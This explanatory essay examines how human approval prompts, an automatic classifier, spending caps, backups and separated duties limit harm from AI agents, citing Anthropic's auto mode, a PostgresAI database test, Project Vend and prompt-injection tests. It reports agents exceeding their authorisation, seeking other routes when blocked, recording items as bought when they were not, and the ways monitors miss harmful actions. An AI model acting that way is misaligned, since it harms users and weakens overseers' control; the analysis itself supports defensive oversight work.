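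Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. At one point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

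The testers may have been less careful than developers are with their own work, since they had nothing to lose in an environment built for the study. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of the prompts with an automatic check. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the testers who saw the dangerous command late had no less at stake than those who saw it early.

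### Why people stop reading prompts

Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful, and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds (both figures are invented). A user who reads every prompt will spend nearly 28 hours reading for each harmful command they find. At 50 prompts a day, that is one every 200 working days. On the other days, approving without reading has the same result as reading, so users learn that the prompts don't matter. Clinicians reacted in much the same way to the false alarms from Epic's sepsis model.

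Skipping the prompts can even be sensible. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, those 28 hours of reading cost about $1,700. That is worth spending to save a database worth $500,000, but not to prevent a harmful command that would cost $100 to fix. However, the prompts for the two commands may look much alike.

People pay more attention when they are asked to approve a plan for a whole task. Claude Code users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. Plans come up less often and concern something the user cares about. Some of the rejections are probably matters of taste, so the figure doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous plan. But it suggests that a few questions about important decisions are a better use of human attention than hundreds about single commands.

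Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off. An assistant that asks about everything can therefore end up with less supervision than one that asks rarely.

### An automatic check instead of the user

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions before they take effect. It skips file reads, and it skips edits inside the project folder because developers can inspect and reverse them later. It compares most other actions with what the user asked for and is supposed to block any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, unless the user has authorised them. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer method. After three blocks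 in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier makes two kinds of mistake, wrongly blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones.

| Test | Version | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Original | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Original | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Original | 5.7% missed |
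| The dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | August 2026 | 11% missed |
| Artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company | August 2026 | 7% missed |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", because it comes from real cases in which an agent did too much while trying to help. With nine misses in 52 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Recognising dangerous commands more reliably would not fix this, because the difficulty is working out how much a vague request permits.

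The check still did far better than the testers. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that the check had allowed. Of the 1,053 commands, 116 got past the check alone and 110 would have got past both the check and the tester, so an inattentive reviewer adds little. A careful reviewer might stop many more. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and still recommends that people review changes to production systems themselves.

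Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Even at a 0.4% rate of wrong blocks, most blocks will be wrong, because harmful actions are rarer still. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, 10,000 actions will produce about 40 wrong blocks and at most one correct one. Sending every block to a person would recreate the original problem on a smaller scale, because nearly all the warnings would be false. Auto mode avoids this because a wrong block usually means only that the agent has to try again.

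### What gets past the check

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a check catches 80% of the harmful ones (all three figures are invented). The agent will attempt a harmful action about once every 10 days. One in five of these attempts will get past the check, so a harmful action will go through about once every 50 days, or about seven times a year.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what each one costs and whether anyone can undo it.

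| Uncaught harmful action | Cost | Expected loss per day | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files that someone can restore | $100 | $2 | $730 |
| A payment to the wrong supplier | $5,000 | $100 | $36,500 |
| A lost database with no backup | $500,000 | $10,000 | $3.65 million |

A company could reduce the expected loss from the database to $2 a day by improving the check until it missed only one harmful action in 25,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take 75,000 harmful test actions without a single miss, and Anthropic had 52 real ones. The company could instead leave the check as it was and keep a backup that reduced the cost of each deletion to $100.

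The example also assumes that the check misses harmful actions at random. But the check may wrongly treat one kind of action as authorised every time, and a company whose agent often takes that kind of action would then get much less than 80% protection.

Using one language model to check another makes such blind spots more likely. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks and then judged its own plans. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans. A conventional program with the puzzle's rules built in could reject every invalid plan. Current models are much better than GPT-4, but the conventional program's advantage doesn't depend on how good the planner is.

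### Limits that work without a better model

The oldest such limit is least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the permissions the task needs. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for an account with read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control instead, and auto mode's check blocked it. If Claude's login had not been allowed to grant that role, the mistake would have been harmless even without the check.

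A spending cap limits the loss from a mistaken payment, but it has to apply to the total as well as to each purchase. An agent that may spend $80 at a time can spend $8,000 in 100 purchases. A company with 50 agents, each with a limit of $1,000, could lose $50,000. If the agents run on the same model and therefore share its flaws, the company could lose the whole sum in one day.

Other actions can be made reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a holding area for a week or delaying payments until the next morning. The delay must be longer than the time people take to notice a mistake. A 48-hour delay is long enough to catch an empty website, which customers will report within minutes, but it offers little protection against a wrong figure in a quarterly report.

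Backups make up for many kinds of mistake, provided the agent can't reach them. PocketOS lost its ordinary backups along with its data because both were stored in the same place. A backup is safer in a separate account, with a password the agent never has access to. Someone also needs to practise restoring it, since otherwise a faulty backup can go unnoticed until it is needed.

Banks and accountants have long separated duties so that whoever proposes an action cannot also approve it and carry it out. The rule works for people because a second person is unlikely to make the same mistake or have the same motive for fraud. How well it works for AI agents depends on how different the second agent is from the first.

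Something other than the model needs to enforce all these limits. A written instruction not to spend more than $80 makes an agent less likely to overspend, while a payment card with an $80 limit prevents it. The difference is greater with goal-directed failures such as those of OpenAI's agents, which looked for another way in when something blocked them.

### Separated duties in a database test

PostgresAI, which sells tools and consulting for the database software Postgres, tested separation of duties in November 2026. Its *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes how leading models changed working databases, each running on two machines under simulated traffic. The models broke the databases 13 times when acting alone.

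The assistants' commands were usually valid but unsafe in the circumstances. Grok 4.7, for instance, removed indexes, which speed up searches, because they looked unused on the main machine, but a second machine relied on them. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score in the test, but it violated an implied rule against restarting the database in all five attempts at one task, and three of those attempts broke the live system.

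PostgresAI's alternative has three parts. A model called the Analyst proposes a change but cannot make it. The system rehearses the change on a copy of the database, and a second model, the Auditor, reviews the results. Only the Actor, a conventional program, can alter the real database, and it carries out only approved steps. When the company ran the models' earlier changes through this system, the system blocked 12 of the 13 harmful ones and approved 377 of the other 378.

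That result is promising, but the test was small and run by an interested party. PostgresAI describes the replay as "retrospective and in-sample", meaning it reused changes from its own test instead of trying new ones. Even if the 13 cases had been new, 12 successes would be compatible with a true rate as low as 64%. Some of the 378 changes were unclassified, so approving them was not necessarily right.

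Rehearsing a change on a copy stops many mechanical faults, such as commands that fail or block other users, without needing a language model. However, the copy can differ from the original. GLM-5.3, acting as a reviewer, approved a dangerous change because it had run quickly on a small table, while Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked almost everything. Two models in separate roles are therefore not automatically safer than one, and a pair that is safe may block too much to be useful.

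### A shop that could lose only so much

An experiment with a real vending business shows how a cap works when an agent performs badly. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the company's chat system, while people stocked the shelves. It was given a starting balance and told it would be bankrupt if the balance fell below zero.

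Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the first version of its office shop, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month, lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. A human manager with this record would probably be fired, but the damage was limited to the shop's small budget.

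Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful phase with newer models and better tools. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claude to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claude still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person checked its purchases.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic says the new agent shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both used the same underlying model. Another agent, which only designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful. Giving agents different jobs seems to have helped more than having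 one supervise the other.

Late in 2025, journalists at The Wall Street Journal tried both versions in their newsroom. They persuaded the first to give away nearly all its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red, according to a reprint of the Journal's article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. In the second version, they won over the chief executive too, and everything was free again. The agent had a starting balance of $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. But it bought a PlayStation 5, which costs several times as much, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit didn't work. Even with nearly 70 journalists in the chat, though, the loss was only about equal to the starting balance.

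A spending cap does not prevent other kinds of harm. In Anthropic's office, both agents were ready to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. They dropped the plan only after a staff member told them about the law. The legal costs of such a contract could have far exceeded the value of the onions.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run the vending machine much better than the AI. Petersson sells this technology, and a trial with about 25 Fortune journalists gave less favorable results. The agent refused their requests for illegal goods, but it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson said agents do best in simple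 businesses. That fits a September report, cited in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), that a full shop run by one of Andon's agents was losing money fast.

### When an attacker chooses the input

The Journal's reporters were playing, but what they did illustrates why an average error rate is a poor guide to deliberate attacks. The average covers the requests that people ordinarily make. Suppose an agent goes wrong on one document in 10,000 in ordinary use. An attacker who finds one such document can send it repeatedly, and the agent may then fail nearly every time. The risk from an attacker depends on whether any weakness exists and how much work it takes to find.

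Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, is the most important case for assistants. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check. OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before the results appeared, so its rate may have changed.

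A rate of 5.83% would be tolerable for random mistakes that do little harm. But an attacker can keep trying, since sending 50 emails costs almost nothing. If attempts are independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 12 attempts and a 95% chance within 50.

The zero is encouraging but doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But repeated attempts at the same scenario probably have similar results, and if the 720 attempts amount to only 72 independent tests, the upper limit rises to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would tune them to the newer model they were targeting.

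Restricting an agent's permissions reduces what an attacker can gain from a successful attack. An agent that summarises emails from strangers is of little use to a thief if it can't send messages, open other files or spend money.

### What tight limits cost

Every limit makes an assistant safer by reducing what it can do. Anthropic reports that in business accounts that have adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review). Some of the difference may be because more productive developers prefer auto mode. But agents that wait for approval certainly waste time, especially when the user is away.

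The costs are easiest to compare for a spending limit. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, and staff spend five minutes on each one above its limit. With a $50 limit, staff deal with 200 refunds, which takes nearly 17 hours. With a $200 limit, they deal with 20, which takes less than two. The higher limit saves 15 hours, worth $450 at $30 an hour. If the agent wrongly pays 1% of the extra 180 refunds, it loses at most $360 a day, so the higher limit is worthwhile. If it wrongly pays 5%, the loss could be as much as $1,800. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

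Limits also take work to set up. A sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can act without affecting anything outside, is safe, but Anthropic notes that developers have to reconfigure it for each new ability. Many useful tasks need access to the internet or to shared systems, and each connection weakens the isolation. Many excessive permissions presumably come about because developers under pressure grant broad access to get the work done.

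Some users set stricter limits when the consequences are greater. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his own coding, often with three or four sessions at once. When Claude reviews other people's code for him, he approves each action himself. He saves his attention for actions that affect other teams, so he sees fewer prompts and has more reason to read them.

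### How far to trust an assistant with important work

Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers, has argued that an AI system cannot be general-purpose, high-stakes and automated at once. Developers can still combine any two. Waymo's cars are automated and high-stakes, but they only drive. A coding agent in a sandbox is general-purpose and automated, but it can't do much damage. If an agent does all kinds of work on a company's live systems, a person should approve what it does.

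The experiment with testers casts doubt on that last arrangement. If a person rejects only 5% of dangerous commands after an hour or two of prompts, the system runs almost as if no one were checking it. Human approval is a real check only when the person has the time and knowledge to disagree, which in practice means asking about far fewer actions.

Narayanan's rule is a judgement about current technology and may not last. Anthropic's advice to review important production changes by hand suggests that the rule still holds for coding agents. The rule also leaves companies some freedom, because they partly control the stakes. For example, they can lower the stakes of an agent's work on a database, without changing the agent, by keeping a separate backup and delaying deletions for a week.

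A stricter position is to keep language models out of safety-critical systems and never give them the power to do anything irreversible. Its supporters point out that a model receives a stranger's text in the same form as its user's instructions and cannot reliably tell them apart. Models also sometimes do the opposite of what a trusted user asked. Safeguards that work 99% of the time will still fail often if millions of people use them.

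An advantage of this position is that it doesn't rely on an error rate that nobody can measure. It is hard to argue against for a reactor or a ventilator, where a single failure can kill, but it is less convincing as a general rule. Nobody can unsend an email, so an assistant that followed the rule literally could draft emails but not send them. People and conventional software also make irreversible mistakes, so refusing to use an assistant is safer only if whatever does the work instead is more reliable.

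Samani and Atkeson, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, propose that as evidence about a model's performance accumulates, a system should change how much it relies on that model. Engineers already treat noisy sensors this way, giving less weight to those that have been inaccurate. A company could check all of an agent's refunds at first, then half, then one in 20. It could also give some of the work to another model, or change which actions the agent may take.

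The method requires the company to record what the model proposed before anyone corrected it. Otherwise, the company measures the whole process, including the corrections. It must also keep checking a random sample even when the results are good, or it won't notice if they get worse. After changing models, it has to estimate the error rate again. Samani and Atkeson acknowledge that there are still few studies of this approach, though the early comparisons they review suggest that it improves performance.

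A robot planner called KnowNo shows how an agent can decide when to ask the user. Its language model scores each possible action by how likely it is to be what the user meant. The developers use examples with known answers to set a threshold that the right action exceeds in, say, 95% of cases. If only one action is above the threshold, the robot performs it. If several are, it asks the user to choose. The robot asks only when the instruction is unclear to it, and the developers can bound how often it fails, as long as future instructions resemble the examples.

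Evidence accumulates too slowly to settle how likely rare disasters are. By the rule of three, after 100,000 refunds without a disaster, the expected loss from a $1 million disaster could still be as high as $30 per refund. Such a record might justify raising the agent's refund limit from $50 to $200, but not giving it control of the company's bank account.

Samani and Atkeson recognise this problem. For errors that matter even when rare, they recommend a separately verified mechanism that stops harmful actions whatever the model proposes. They are close to the stricter position on those actions, but differ from it on work such as paying invoices or answering customers, where a mistake does significant but limited harm and a large company can collect enough evidence in a few days.
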